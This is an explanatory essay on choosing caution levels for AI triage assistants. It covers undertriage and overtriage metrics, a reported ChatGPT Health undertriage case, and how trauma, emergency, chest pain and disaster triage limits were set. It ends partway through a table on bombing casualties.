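# How Cautious an AI Triage Assistant Should Be

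## What triage is and what a caution level is

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, or by what kind of care they need. Most people encounter it in a hospital emergency department, where a nurse speaks with each new arrival and decides who goes straight in and who waits. The nurse has to weigh the patient's complaint, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and medical history. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a qualitative study, puts the time available at three to five minutes. Many hospitals record the result on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Similar sorting happens on telephone advice lines, at ambulance dispatch desks, and now in conversations with chatbots.

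Triage often goes wrong even without an AI assistant. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the protocol for a research project on triage accuracy, cites error rates between 14.5 and 33 percent, despite the use of validated scales. A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake that harm very different people.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they were by the reference standard, the later judgement or outcome assessors use to decide whether a triage decision was right. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a clear case from a test of ChatGPT Health, the health feature of OpenAI's chatbot. Given an asthma scenario, the chatbot identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. If a real patient had followed that advice, nearly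 all the harm would have fallen on them, possibly within hours. OpenAI has since changed the underlying models, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a newer one is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

Overtriage is the opposite mistake, rating a patient as more urgent than the reference standard does. For example, a chatbot might send a healthy adult with a two-day-old sore throat, who is breathing and swallowing normally, to the emergency department at eleven at night. He would lose a night's sleep, and somebody would have to pay for the visit. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied three American emergency departments where the hospital took in an average of $1,698 per visit before physicians' fees, though a sore throat would presumably cost less than the average case. The expense matters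 more to some users than to others. Among people who had used AI tools for health information, 19 percent told the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason.

The rest of the harm from overtriage falls on other patients. If enough people come in with sore throats, they will delay care for someone further back in the queue who is having a heart attack. That delay is hard to trace to the advice that caused it, so overtriage can look harmless when cases are examined one at a time.

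### Counting the errors

To distinguish the measures, suppose 10,000 people contact a service and 500 of them have true emergencies. Real triage has more than two levels, but for now the service either sends a person to urgent care or does not. Suppose it sends 450 of the 500 people with emergencies and 1,900 of the other 9,500.

Its sensitivity, the share of true emergencies it sends to urgent care, is 450 out of 500, or 90 percent. The miss rate is the remainder: 50 out of 500, or 10 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that the service sends to urgent care, here 1,900 out of 9,500, or 20 percent. (Medical papers more often report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate and so 80 percent here.)

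The false omission rate, which is easy to confuse with the miss rate, is the share of patients *not* sent to urgent care who turn out to be emergencies. The service did not send 7,650 people to urgent care, and 50 of them were emergencies, so its false omission rate was about 0.65 percent. The miss rate divides the same 50 people by the total number of emergencies instead. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that more than 99 percent of the people its product did not send to urgent care were not emergencies, even though the product missed one emergency in ten. A service that sent nobody to urgent care would miss every emergency and still have a false omission rate of only 5 percent, because only 5 percent of the callers were emergencies.

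None of these rates is a fixed property of the software. Suppose the system estimates for each person the probability of an emergency and recommends urgent care above some cut-off, the referral threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies and raises more false alarms. The same system might behave in any of these ways on the 10,000 contacts:

| Setting | Emergencies missed | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate | False omission rate |
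|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 100 | 20% | 950 | 10% | 1.16% |
| Middle threshold | 50 | 10% | 1,900 | 20% | 0.65% |
| Low threshold | 25 | 5% | 3,325 | 35% | 0.40% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that a system produces at its actual threshold. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, measures how well the system ranks patients by risk. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

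As the threshold drops, each additional emergency caught comes with more false alarms. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 50 more emergencies but adds 950 false alarms, or 19 per additional emergency. Going from the middle to the low threshold catches another 25 but adds 1,425 false alarms, or 57 per additional emergency. The ratio rises because the system has already caught the obvious emergencies and has to flag many people who look nearly well to find the rest.

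Published studies report the area under the curve far more often than the operating point. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage, and pooled four on adult emergency patients to get an area of 0.874, which is high. They warn that such a figure does not establish that a system is better at the thresholds where clinicians make decisions. The area averages over the whole curve, while a hospital operates at one point on it. They also projected that, per 10,000 emergency department visits, AI assistance might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and no hospital has observed them. Even so, somebody has to decide whether missing fewer critical illnesses would justify the extra false alarms.

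### How likely, and how bad

That decision requires more than a risk estimate, because every triage decision depends on both how likely an emergency is and how bad each of the two errors would be.

If 100 people each have a 4 percent chance of having an emergency, sending them all to urgent care means about 96 needless trips, and sending none means about 4 missed emergencies. The 4 percent comes from medical knowledge. More knowledge might sharpen that estimate, but we would still have to judge whether 4 missed emergencies are worse than 96 needless trips. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip, the 4 missed emergencies are as bad as 40 needless trips, which is less than 96, so everyone should stay home. If it is fifty times as bad, they are as bad as 200 needless trips, so everyone should go. This multiplier is called the cost ratio, and changing it can reverse the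 right advice even when the patients and their estimated risk stay the same.

A system's caution level, or risk posture, is how readily it recommends urgent care when it is unsure. It reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, which the system applies to its estimate of how likely an emergency is. Changing the caution level moves the system along its ROC curve. Better medical knowledge raises the curve itself, so the system can miss fewer emergencies at the same false-alarm rate.

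The distinction matters in practice because the estimate of danger and the step from danger to advice can fail separately and need different fixes. In the asthma scenario, the chatbot's explanation included the warning signs, so it may have estimated the danger adequately but failed to turn that estimate into suitable advice. If so, more medical training would not address the problem. But a chatbot's explanation may not reflect what produced its recommendation, so an observer cannot tell from one conversation which part failed.

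### Three kinds of AI triage assistant

Products called "AI triage" differ in who receives their output, and so in who can catch a mistake.

*Chatbots and symptom checkers* advise the public directly. Symptom checkers, an older type of tool, ask a series of questions about symptoms and suggest what to do. ChatGPT is the largest current example of a chatbot used this way. In July 2026 OpenAI opened a feature to adults across the United States that lets them connect their medical records to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day,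 but Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) gives 40 million as the number of American adults using ChatGPT Health.

Most of those questions are not triage but are about things like lab results, insurance and diets. Surveys give a better idea of how many people use a chatbot to decide on care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 had used a chatbot for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults had used one to try to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 percent had used one to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is triage whether or not the chatbot was designed for it. Regular use is growing fast. KFF found that 29 percent of adults used AI for health information at least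 monthly in May 2026, up from 17 percent two years earlier.

Here only the user, or someone with them, can catch an error. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, which is sensible advice about a cholesterol result but circular for someone deciding whether to see a provider at all. Among people who consult AI about health at least monthly, 69 percent told KFF they were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. That confidence is not evidence of skill, and a person who could reliably recognise the early signs of respiratory failure would have less need to ask. If a chatbot sends someone to hospital needlessly, a clinician there can correct the mistake, but a clinician may never see someone it wrongly tells to stay at home.

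*Software that advises a triage nurse* puts a professional between the output and the patient. One example is TriageGO, the system studied by Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind it. It uses age, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to predict the probability of three outcomes: critical care (which includes death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. The probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The caution level is set by the thresholds, which are separate from the predictions and which people could in principle inspect and debate.

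The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and may overrule it. After the three departments adopted the system, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, and the median stay fell by 19 minutes. The software corrected an error if the reclassified patients had previously been overtriaged, but introduced one if some of them were sicker than they looked. Counts of visits by level can't show which happened.

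Other systems work similarly. A tool called KATE alerts nurses when a different level may fit a patient better, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* reports that it has spread to five more emergency departments in one Massachusetts health system. Nine pilot departments in Shanghai were using another system by the summer of 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey of the nurses working with it. In all of these systems, the safeguard is a nurse who has three to five minutes per patient.

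*Software that reorders a specialist's worklist* is used further inside the hospital. For example, it flags scans in a radiologist's queue that seem to show something dangerous, so that the radiologist can read them sooner. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one such product, made by Aidoc, in January. It checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven problems, including appendicitis and bowel obstruction. Under the American definition of this class of software, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the device removes no case from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every case. If the software misses a finding, a specialist therefore still reads the scan, just not sooner than usual. But a false alarm slightly delays other patients, because a radiologist can read only one scan at a time.

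Operating points are also easiest to find for this kind of AI triage. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution* reports a mean sensitivity of 97 percent and a mean specificity of 98 percent for the new findings, or a mean miss rate of 3 percent and a mean false-alarm rate of 2 percent. These figures describe how well the software recognizes findings on images. They do not apply to judging how ill someone is from a typed conversation, which is a different problem.

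### The question

All of these systems have a caution level, even if nobody chose one. TriageGO's is set by its thresholds. A general-purpose chatbot may have no identifiable threshold, but over a thousand conversations it will tell some people to go to hospital and others to stay home, and that pattern is its caution level. Its default caution level is the one it shows when nobody has told it how to weigh the two errors.

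The right caution level for such a system depends on how bad the errors are and who gets to judge that. Checking whether the system holds that level requires measurement, which is already in dispute. The Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health undertriaged more than half of the emergencies in their test, and OpenAI told Digital Health that the study does not reflect how people typically use the product. Emergency medicine faced both problems long before chatbots existed. Its best-known answer is the trauma surgeons' limit of 5 percent undertriage. Given the 10,000 contacts, the first question about that limit is what the 5 percent is a percentage of.

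## How trauma surgeons came to accept 5 percent undertriage

Paramedics at a car crash have to choose between the nearest hospital and a trauma centre, a hospital that keeps surgeons, operating rooms and blood ready for serious injuries. The American College of Surgeons, which publishes standards for trauma centres in the United States, defined undertriage in its 2006 manual as taking a major trauma patient to a hospital that is not a trauma centre. The College wanted this to happen to fewer than 5 percent of major trauma patients, so the limit originally applied to the miss rate.

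The College defined major trauma mainly by the Injury Severity Score, which dates from 1974. Hospital staff grade the injuries in each region of the body, square the grades of the three worst-hit regions and add the squares. A single grade 4 injury therefore gives a score of 16, the minimum for major trauma. *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) reports that a score of 16 corresponded to a mortality of 10 percent. Paramedics cannot calculate the score at the roadside, because it depends on injuries that scans and surgery reveal later.

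Suppose a region's ambulances carry 1,000 injured people a year, 100 of them with major trauma. To stay under the limit, paramedics could take at most 4 of those 100 to an ordinary hospital. In return, the College accepted that 25 to 50 percent of the other 900, or 225 to 450 people, would go to a trauma centre without needing one. At the top of that range, the trauma centre would receive between four and five patients without major trauma for every patient with it.

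### The limits, edition by edition

The American College of Surgeons first published criteria for trauma centres in 1976 and has verified hospitals against them since 1987, according to its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022). In the manual's 2006 edition, the College's Committee on Trauma wrote that "it was generally agreed" that 25 to 50 percent overtriage was acceptable for keeping undertriage below 5 percent, as quoted by Davis and colleagues. The agreement must therefore be older than that edition.

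The 2014 edition kept the undertriage limit and narrowed the range for overtriage to 25 to 35 percent, on the grounds that "most agree" on that range. In the region with 1,000 injured people, this change lowers the maximum number of unneeded trips from 450 to 315. Medical Xpress' *ACS COT releases sixth edition of resources for optimal care* (2014) reports that the College aimed to make its criteria clearer and more measurable in that edition.

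The committee also applied the idea of undertriage inside the hospital. When an ambulance is on its way, a trauma centre decides whether to call its full trauma team, with a senior surgeon, or a smaller group. The 2014 manual introduced a way of counting errors in that decision, known as the matrix. It counted a patient with a score of 16 or more as undertriaged if the centre did not call the full team, even if the paramedics had chosen the right hospital. The matrix divides the number of undertriaged patients by the number of all patients who did not get the full team. The result is a false omission rate, which is usually lower than the miss rate.

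Under the new count, trauma centres also had to identify possible cases of undertriage and overtriage and review them every quarter, along with the rates. If a hospital failed to do so, the College's reviewers could record a criterion deficiency, a formal mark against it, when they came to verify it.

For the seventh edition, released in March 2022, the committee tried to eliminate standards wherever possible and cut the total from 387 to 110 (American College of Surgeons, 2022). The College has revised that edition three times, most recently in July 2025. It stays in use until October 2027, when *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (American College of Surgeons, 2026), released this October, takes effect.

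| Edition | Undertriage limit | Overtriage range | Decision assessed | Review of triage errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | under 5% | 25–50% | choice of hospital | systems should monitor rates |
| 2014 | 5% | 25–35% | choice of hospital, and whether to call the full team | every quarter |
| 2022, as revised in July 2025 | none stated | none stated | mainly whether to call the full team | required, no interval stated |

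### What the College requires now

The current standards on calling the trauma team and on performance improvement no longer set a percentage limit for undertriage or overtriage. In the American College of Surgeons' *2022 Standards Q&A*, someone asks whether earlier requirements that were not carried over still apply, and gives undertriage as the example. The College answers that the 2022 standards can stand alone, and that hospitals should flag both undertriage and overtriage for review.

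Chapter 5 of the standards tells trauma centres when to call the full team. Their criteria must include at least these eight:

- blood pressure below 90 in an adult, or low for the patient's age in a child
- a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen
- a score below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, because of an injury
- a transfer from another hospital who still needs blood transfusions
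- a patient who arrives directly from the scene with a breathing tube already in place
- breathing trouble, or an urgent need for a breathing tube
- a transfer from another hospital with continuing breathing trouble
- the emergency physician's discretion

Staff can check every item on this list when the patient arrives or earlier, whereas the Injury Severity Score becomes available only after the decision. The last item also allows a worried physician to call the full team for a patient who meets none of the other seven. The list therefore sets a minimum level of caution without stating an error rate.

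Chapter 7 requires each trauma centre to have a written plan for finding and reviewing problems, with a minimum set of audit filters, which are categories of event that trigger a review. One filter is the accuracy of the hospital's rules for calling the trauma team. The July 2025 revision added the words "over and under triage rates" to this filter, and the American College of Surgeons' *July 2025 Change Log* (2025) calls the addition a clarification, not a new requirement. Separate filters cover whether staff followed those rules and whether paramedics followed the regional rules for choosing a hospital. The centre must also document its attempts to correct problems and show that improvements last. The standards still require a quarterly review of data quality, but they no longer set an interval for reviewing triage errors.

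So a trauma centre still has to know its undertriage rate, but no longer has to keep it under 5 percent. The College still sets other numerical targets. The same edition requires the trauma surgeon to reach the bedside within 15 minutes in at least 80 percent of full-team calls at the larger centres, and requires hospitals to screen at least 80 percent of admitted trauma patients over the age of 12 for alcohol misuse. A hospital can meet targets like these by organising its staff well, whereas its undertriage rate depends partly on injuries that nobody could see at the time.

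### Agreement without a derivation

"Generally agreed" and "most agree" describe a consensus among experienced surgeons, who had seen patients die in hospitals that could not operate on them in time. Their consensus deserves some weight, but it does not explain why the limit should be 5 percent and not 3 or 8, or why the acceptable ceiling for overtriage should fall from 50 to 35 percent. Davis and colleagues looked for studies validating the ranges in either manual and found none.

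The limits assume that undertriage harms people, and the evidence for that is better. Davis and colleagues cite a study of 1,112 patients in which those who did not first go to a trauma centre had 3.8 times the odds of dying. They also cite a study of patients already at a trauma centre, in which the undertriaged had about twice the odds of death after adjusting for injury severity. *Undertriage after severe injury among United States trauma center* (2018) covered 348,394 severely injured patients and found that the odds of death were about a third higher for the undertriaged.

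These are observational studies with different definitions of undertriage, which may be why their estimates vary so much. They all support reducing undertriage, but they can't show how far to reduce it, because that also depends on what it takes to catch each additional patient.

### Testing the limits

Jammula and colleagues (2018) tested whether hospitals that meet the undertriage limit have fewer deaths, using records of 404,315 patients at 27 trauma centres in Pennsylvania. They found no clear link between meeting the limit and survival. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.06 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no difference.

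This is weak evidence against the limit. The interval is wide enough to include a difference in mortality that any hospital would care about, and the huge number of patients came from only 27 centres. Jammula and colleagues also found that every centre had an overtriage rate above 52 percent, outside even the generous range of 2006. No centre met both limits, so there were none to compare with the rest.

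A second way is to ask what meeting the limit would take. Mohan and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the feasibility of the American College of Surgeons' benchmarks*, studied injured people in Pennsylvania whom ambulances had first taken to ordinary hospitals. Physicians there have to decide whom to send on to a trauma centre. To get undertriage below 5 percent, they would have had to transfer about five times as many patients. (Davis and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase in the capacity of trauma centres, which would be a larger demand.)

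Another study that Davis and colleagues cite used national emergency department records and produced a much smaller figure. It estimated that the larger trauma centres would need 51 percent more capacity to take in every major trauma patient who was going elsewhere. The two estimates have different baselines, but much of the gap probably comes from which patients each one counts. The 51 percent covers only patients who actually had major trauma. Physicians cannot pick out exactly those patients, so they would also have to transfer many others who looked similar. Mohan and colleagues concluded that physicians at ordinary hospitals would need to get better at telling serious injuries from lesser ones.

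Changing the caution level reduces one error only by increasing the other, so a hospital that must reduce both needs a better ROC curve. The 2014 limits were 5 percent for undertriage and 35 percent for overtriage. If a hospital's curve does not reach that point, no threshold will satisfy both limits, and the hospital can meet them only by triaging more accurately.

Harrigan (2023) describes a trauma centre that changed its workflow so that staff followed the criteria for calling the trauma team more consistently. Undertriage fell below the 5 percent target, but overtriage rose and the share of patients triaged correctly went down. Since staff were following the criteria, the remaining errors came from the criteria themselves.

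### The price of the last few patients

Whether the extra caution is worth its cost is a third test. Newgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults Served by Emergency Medical Services*, used data on 79,937 injured adults in six regions of the western United States. They read the College's limits as a sensitivity of at least 95 percent and a specificity of at least 65 percent, and compared three strategies for choosing a hospital. If we apply their error rates to the region with 1,000 injured people, the results look like this:

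| Strategy | Major trauma patients missed (of 100) | Others sent to a trauma centre (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity | 29 | 302 |
| Practice at the time | 13 | 324 |
| High sensitivity | 1 | 746 |
| *2014 limits* | *under 5* | *225–315* |

None of the three strategies meets both limits. Practice at the time came close to the overtriage limit but missed more than twice as many patients as the College allowed. The high-sensitivity strategy missed almost nobody but sent most people without major trauma to a trauma centre.

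Moving from moderate sensitivity to the practice of the time catches 16 more major trauma patients and adds about 22 unneeded trips, which is well worth it. Moving on to high sensitivity catches about 11 more patients and adds 422 unneeded trips, or about 37 for each additional patient caught.

Newgard and colleagues found the same pattern in the cost per quality-adjusted life-year, which is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. The first step cost about $88,000 per year gained. The second cost about $1.3 million, far above the $100,000 they set as the most worth paying. Across a trauma system, high sensitivity would have saved 3.7 more lives a year at a cost of $8.78 million.

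The $2.4 million spent to save one life might save more lives elsewhere in a health system, even if it seems a fair price. The $100,000 threshold is meant to capture that comparison. Newgard and colleagues' evidence suggests that the 5 percent undertriage limit was not worth its cost with the triage methods of 2006 to 2008. If paramedics could recognise major trauma more accurately, reaching 95 percent sensitivity would require far fewer unneeded trips, and the limit might then be worth its cost.

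### How often triage meets the limit

Whether American trauma care meets the 5 percent limit depends on which patients we count. In the 2018 study of 348,394 severely injured patients, only 3.3 percent were undertriaged. But those patients had already reached a hospital equipped for them, a trauma centre that the College or a state had verified. In the national study that produced the 51 percent estimate, which drew on all emergency departments, more than a third of major trauma patients were undertriaged.

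Paramedics' decisions also fall short. The current national guideline for field triage, revised in 2021, divides its criteria into two groups. Patients with signs of high risk, such as very low blood pressure, should go to the highest-level trauma centre within reach. Those with signs of moderate risk, such as certain kinds of crash, should go to a trauma centre if possible, but not necessarily one of the highest level. *Under-triage and Over-triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (Lupton et al., 2023) reviewed research on earlier versions of the guideline for the revision. In most of the studies, undertriage exceeded 5 percent, and the rates were higher among older people.

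If paramedics choose the wrong hospital, a physician there can still transfer the patient, but often nobody does. Bryce and colleagues examined 146,816 visits in 2019 by severely injured adults who went first to an ordinary hospital or to a Level III trauma centre, a smaller kind that mostly treats mild and moderate injuries. In 84,695 of those visits, or 58 percent, the hospital admitted the patient instead of transferring them to a larger trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) reports that about a third of all severely injured patients start at hospitals like these. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about one severely injured patient in five never reaches a larger trauma centre, roughly four times the old 5 percent limit.

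Not all of those cases were mistakes. Bryce and colleagues counted Level III centres as the wrong place for a severe injury, whereas the 2006 limit concerned hospitals that were not trauma centres at all. National billing-style records also do not show why a physician kept a particular patient. Patients aged 80 or over had 68 percent higher odds of staying where they were, and some may have preferred to be near their families. The medical benefit of a large trauma centre is also less certain for older people, since some studies have found lower mortality there and others have found no difference.

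Other patterns are harder to justify. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had 44 percent higher odds of not being transferred. Compared with rural hospitals, city hospitals had more than five times the odds of keeping a patient, although they were presumably closer to a larger trauma centre. Even if the country achieved 5 percent undertriage, that average could hide differences like these.

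### The value of a limit that few meet

The best argument for the limit is that it gave hospitals permission to overtriage. When a surgeon is called in at three in the morning for a patient with bruises, everyone involved sees the waste. Deaths caused by not calling the surgeon are much rarer, and staff may blame the injury instead of the decision. Hospitals that respond only to the mistakes they notice will gradually call surgeons less often. By printing the two rates side by side, the College told hospitals in advance that missing few patients would require many unneeded call-outs, and that a low overtriage rate might be a sign that they were missing too many.

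A second argument is that reviewers could act on the number. Staff who find 9 percent undertriage when the limit is 5 percent have a reason to pull the charts and look for a cause, and the limit need not be exactly right for that purpose. This argument has been weaker since 2022, when the College dropped the limits but kept the duty to measure and review both errors. It evidently believes that hospitals can review errors without the limits. Comparing undertriage before and after the change would test that belief, but nobody has yet published such a comparison.

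One argument against the limit is that it is arbitrary, and an arbitrary target can encourage habits that don't help patients. When all 27 trauma centres in a state exceed the overtriage range, staff learn that exceeding it has no consequences, and they may come to treat the undertriage limit the same way. A hospital under pressure to report less than 5 percent undertriage can also choose a denominator that makes its rate look lower, such as the one in the 2014 matrix.

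The trauma surgeons' reasoning has held up better than their 5 percent limit. They were right to treat undertriage as the worse error, to state how much overtriage they would accept in exchange, and to make hospitals examine individual cases. But the limit has no published derivation, and most American trauma systems have never achieved it across all severely injured patients. A company that promised "under 5 percent undertriage, in line with trauma surgery" for its AI triage assistant would be relying on a limit that surgeons no longer enforce.

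## How limits were set for emergency departments, chest pain, disasters and AI devices

Most people who come to an emergency department have no major injury, and the scale American nurses use to sort them includes no limit on undertriage or overtriage. Other parts of medicine have set numerical limits by asking clinicians, studying deaths, or negotiating with a regulator.

### Emergency departments: targets for time, not for error

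More than 70 percent of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress can justify level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the visit will take. Blood tests, scans and intravenous drugs count, but tablets and simple dressings don't. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

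The scale does not define "high-risk" precisely, so the level of caution depends partly on each nurse. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined triage decisions in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on which later treatments would show that a patient had been critically ill, and a computer compared those treatments with the level the triage nurse had chosen. A level 3 patient who later needed a breathing tube counted as undertriaged, while a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resources counted as overtriaged.

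By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of visits and overtriaged 28.9 percent. The undertriage rate isn't directly comparable to the trauma surgeons' 5 percent, because it is a share of all visits, and most visits were never emergencies. Of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses put 65.9 percent at level 1 or 2 and missed the other 34 percent. The missed patients included some with strokes at level 4 and some in septic shock at level 3. Nurses did better with the sickest patients, who needed life-saving treatment within an hour, putting 14 percent of them at level 3 or below.

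In about two-thirds of the undertriaged visits, however, the error may have mattered little, for example because a level 5 patient needed one blood test. Without those cases, undertriage falls to 1.1 percent of visits. The same hospitals could report an undertriage rate of 1, 3 or 34 percent, depending on how they calculated it.

The rates also varied between hospitals in the same health system that used the same scale, threefold for undertriage and two-and-a-half-fold for overtriage. Black patients had an 18.5 percent higher risk of undertriage than white patients after adjustment for other characteristics. Sax and colleagues suggest that health systems could set acceptable levels for both errors once they better understand how each affects patients. The researchers did not measure patients' outcomes. A fifth version of the scale has since replaced the one they studied.

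Canadian emergency physicians and nurses developed their own five-level scale in 1997. Each level has a target for how soon the patient should receive care. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* gives the targets as immediate care for level 1 and 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for levels 2 to 5. The original guidelines also set the share of patients for whom a department should meet each target, from 98 percent at level 1 to 80 percent at level 5. Elkum, Barrett and Al-Omran (2011), in *Canadian Emergency DepartmentTriage and Acuity Scale*, used such shares, called fractile response rates, to report waiting times at a Saudi hospital.

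These targets explicitly allow some patients to wait too long, and a hospital can check them by timing the waits. But they don't measure whether the nurse chose the right level. If a nurse puts a stroke patient at level 4 and a doctor arrives after 55 minutes, the department has still met its target.

The target times have no firmer basis than the surgeons' 5 percent. *Emergency centre triage category allocations and their associated patient flow timeframes* describes the targets in several triage systems as mostly arbitrary, though based on reasonable expert opinion. They can also be hard to meet. At a hospital in Trinidad that used a modified Canadian scale, *An Evaluation of a Modified CTAS at an Accident and Emergency Department* (Pooransingh, Boppana and Dialsingh, 2018) found a median wait of 31 minutes in the second most urgent category, about twice the Canadian target. Canada's emergency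 physicians now also recommend targets for all patients together. *Temporal trends in emergency department volumes and crowding metrics* gives these as a median wait of one hour to see a physician, with 90 percent of patients seen within three hours.

### Chest pain: asking physicians what they would accept

Chest pain accounts for more than 7 million emergency visits a year in the United States, according to *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019). As few as one in ten of these patients has an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a sudden loss of blood flow that threatens one). The first examination and heart tracing can't rule it out. Physicians still have to send most of these patients home, knowing that a few will soon have a heart attack.

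Than, Herbert, Flaws and colleagues surveyed emergency clinicians about what risk of a major adverse cardiac event is acceptable soon after discharge. Such events usually include death, a heart attack, or a procedure to reopen a blocked artery. Emergency medicine took a figure of about 1 percent from the survey. The 2013 paper is included in the chest pain readings of *An Observation Medicine Curriculum for Emergency Medicine Education*.

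Emergency physicians call this a miss rate, but it is a false omission rate because it is a share of the patients sent home. Physicians can meet the 1 percent limit while missing far more than 1 percent of cardiac events.

Professional bodies have since used the figure in their advice, though not uniformly. The main American guideline on chest pain, published in 2021, defines low risk as less than a 1 percent chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days. The American College of Emergency Physicians was looser in its 2018 policy, which endorsed the HEART score. The score adds up points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The College wrote that a score of 3 or below predicts a miss rate between 0 and 2 percent.

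In practice, the event rate among patients with low scores can be above or below 1 percent. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* cites a review of more than 11,000 patients in which 1.6 percent of those with low scores had an event. It also cites studies with repeated troponin tests that found much lower rates, and notes that current guidelines recommend using such scores to support clinical judgement, not replace it.

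Whether physicians meet the 1 percent limit can depend on which events count. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, physicians sent 926 hospital patients home, and 20 of them (2.2 percent) had a major cardiac event within 30 days. But only 0.5 percent died, had a heart attack or needed an emergency procedure, so the physicians met the limit under this narrower definition. Most of the other events were presumably planned procedures, and going home before one of those is not a serious harm. Weinstock and colleagues argue for redefining the outcomes used in chest pain research.

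A survey at least shows whose opinion a limit represents, and other researchers can repeat it. But the respondents to this one were the clinicians who would face the blame or the lawsuit after a missed heart attack. Patients bear the other burdens, including unnecessary tests and nights in hospital, and they might have chosen a different number.

### Disasters: when overtriage costs lives

After a bombing, a hospital may receive more casualties in an hour than it can treat in a day. Every surgeon examining someone with cuts and bruises is unavailable to someone bleeding internally.

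Suppose a hospital has four trauma bays, each patient occupies one for an hour, and staff cannot tell at the door who is critically injured. If rescuers send eight people, including all four who are critical, the average wait is half an hour. If they are more cautious and send sixteen people, including the same four, they still miss nobody, but the average wait triples to an hour and a half.

Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, looked for this effect in published reports of 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. They could grade the injuries of 1,339 people who survived the initial blast. Of these, 251 were critically injured. The 31 who later died were all in this group, so the death rate among the critically injured, or critical mortality, was 12.4 percent. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From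 Terrorist Bombings*, prefers this measure because most survivors have minor injuries, and including them makes the death rate look low however well or badly the hospitals perform.

On average, 59 percent of the people whom rescuers hospitalised or evacuated were not critically injured. Frykberg and Tepas call this the overtriage rate. It is a share of the people sent, so it is usually much higher than a false-alarm rate. In the example of 10,000 contacts, the false-alarm rate at the middle threshold was 20 percent, but 81 percent of the people sent to urgent care had no emergency. Across the major bombings, critical mortality rose in a straight line with overtriage. The r² was 0.845, meaning that overtriage statistically accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in critical mortality.

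That is a remarkably tight fit for data that included only 31 deaths. The analysis also compared whole bombings, which differed in many other ways. A more powerful bomb, for example, causes worse injuries and probably also more confusion about whom to send. After the 1983 attack on the American barracks in Beirut, six of the seven late deaths were among people whom rescuers reached and treated more than six hours after the blast, and better sorting would not have got them out sooner.

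Frykberg gives enough figures to work out overtriage for four sets of bombings, if we assume that every critically injured survivor went to hospital:

| Bombing | Overtriage among those hospitalised | Critical mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 10% |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 66% | 29% |
| Bologna, 1980 | 73% | 23% |
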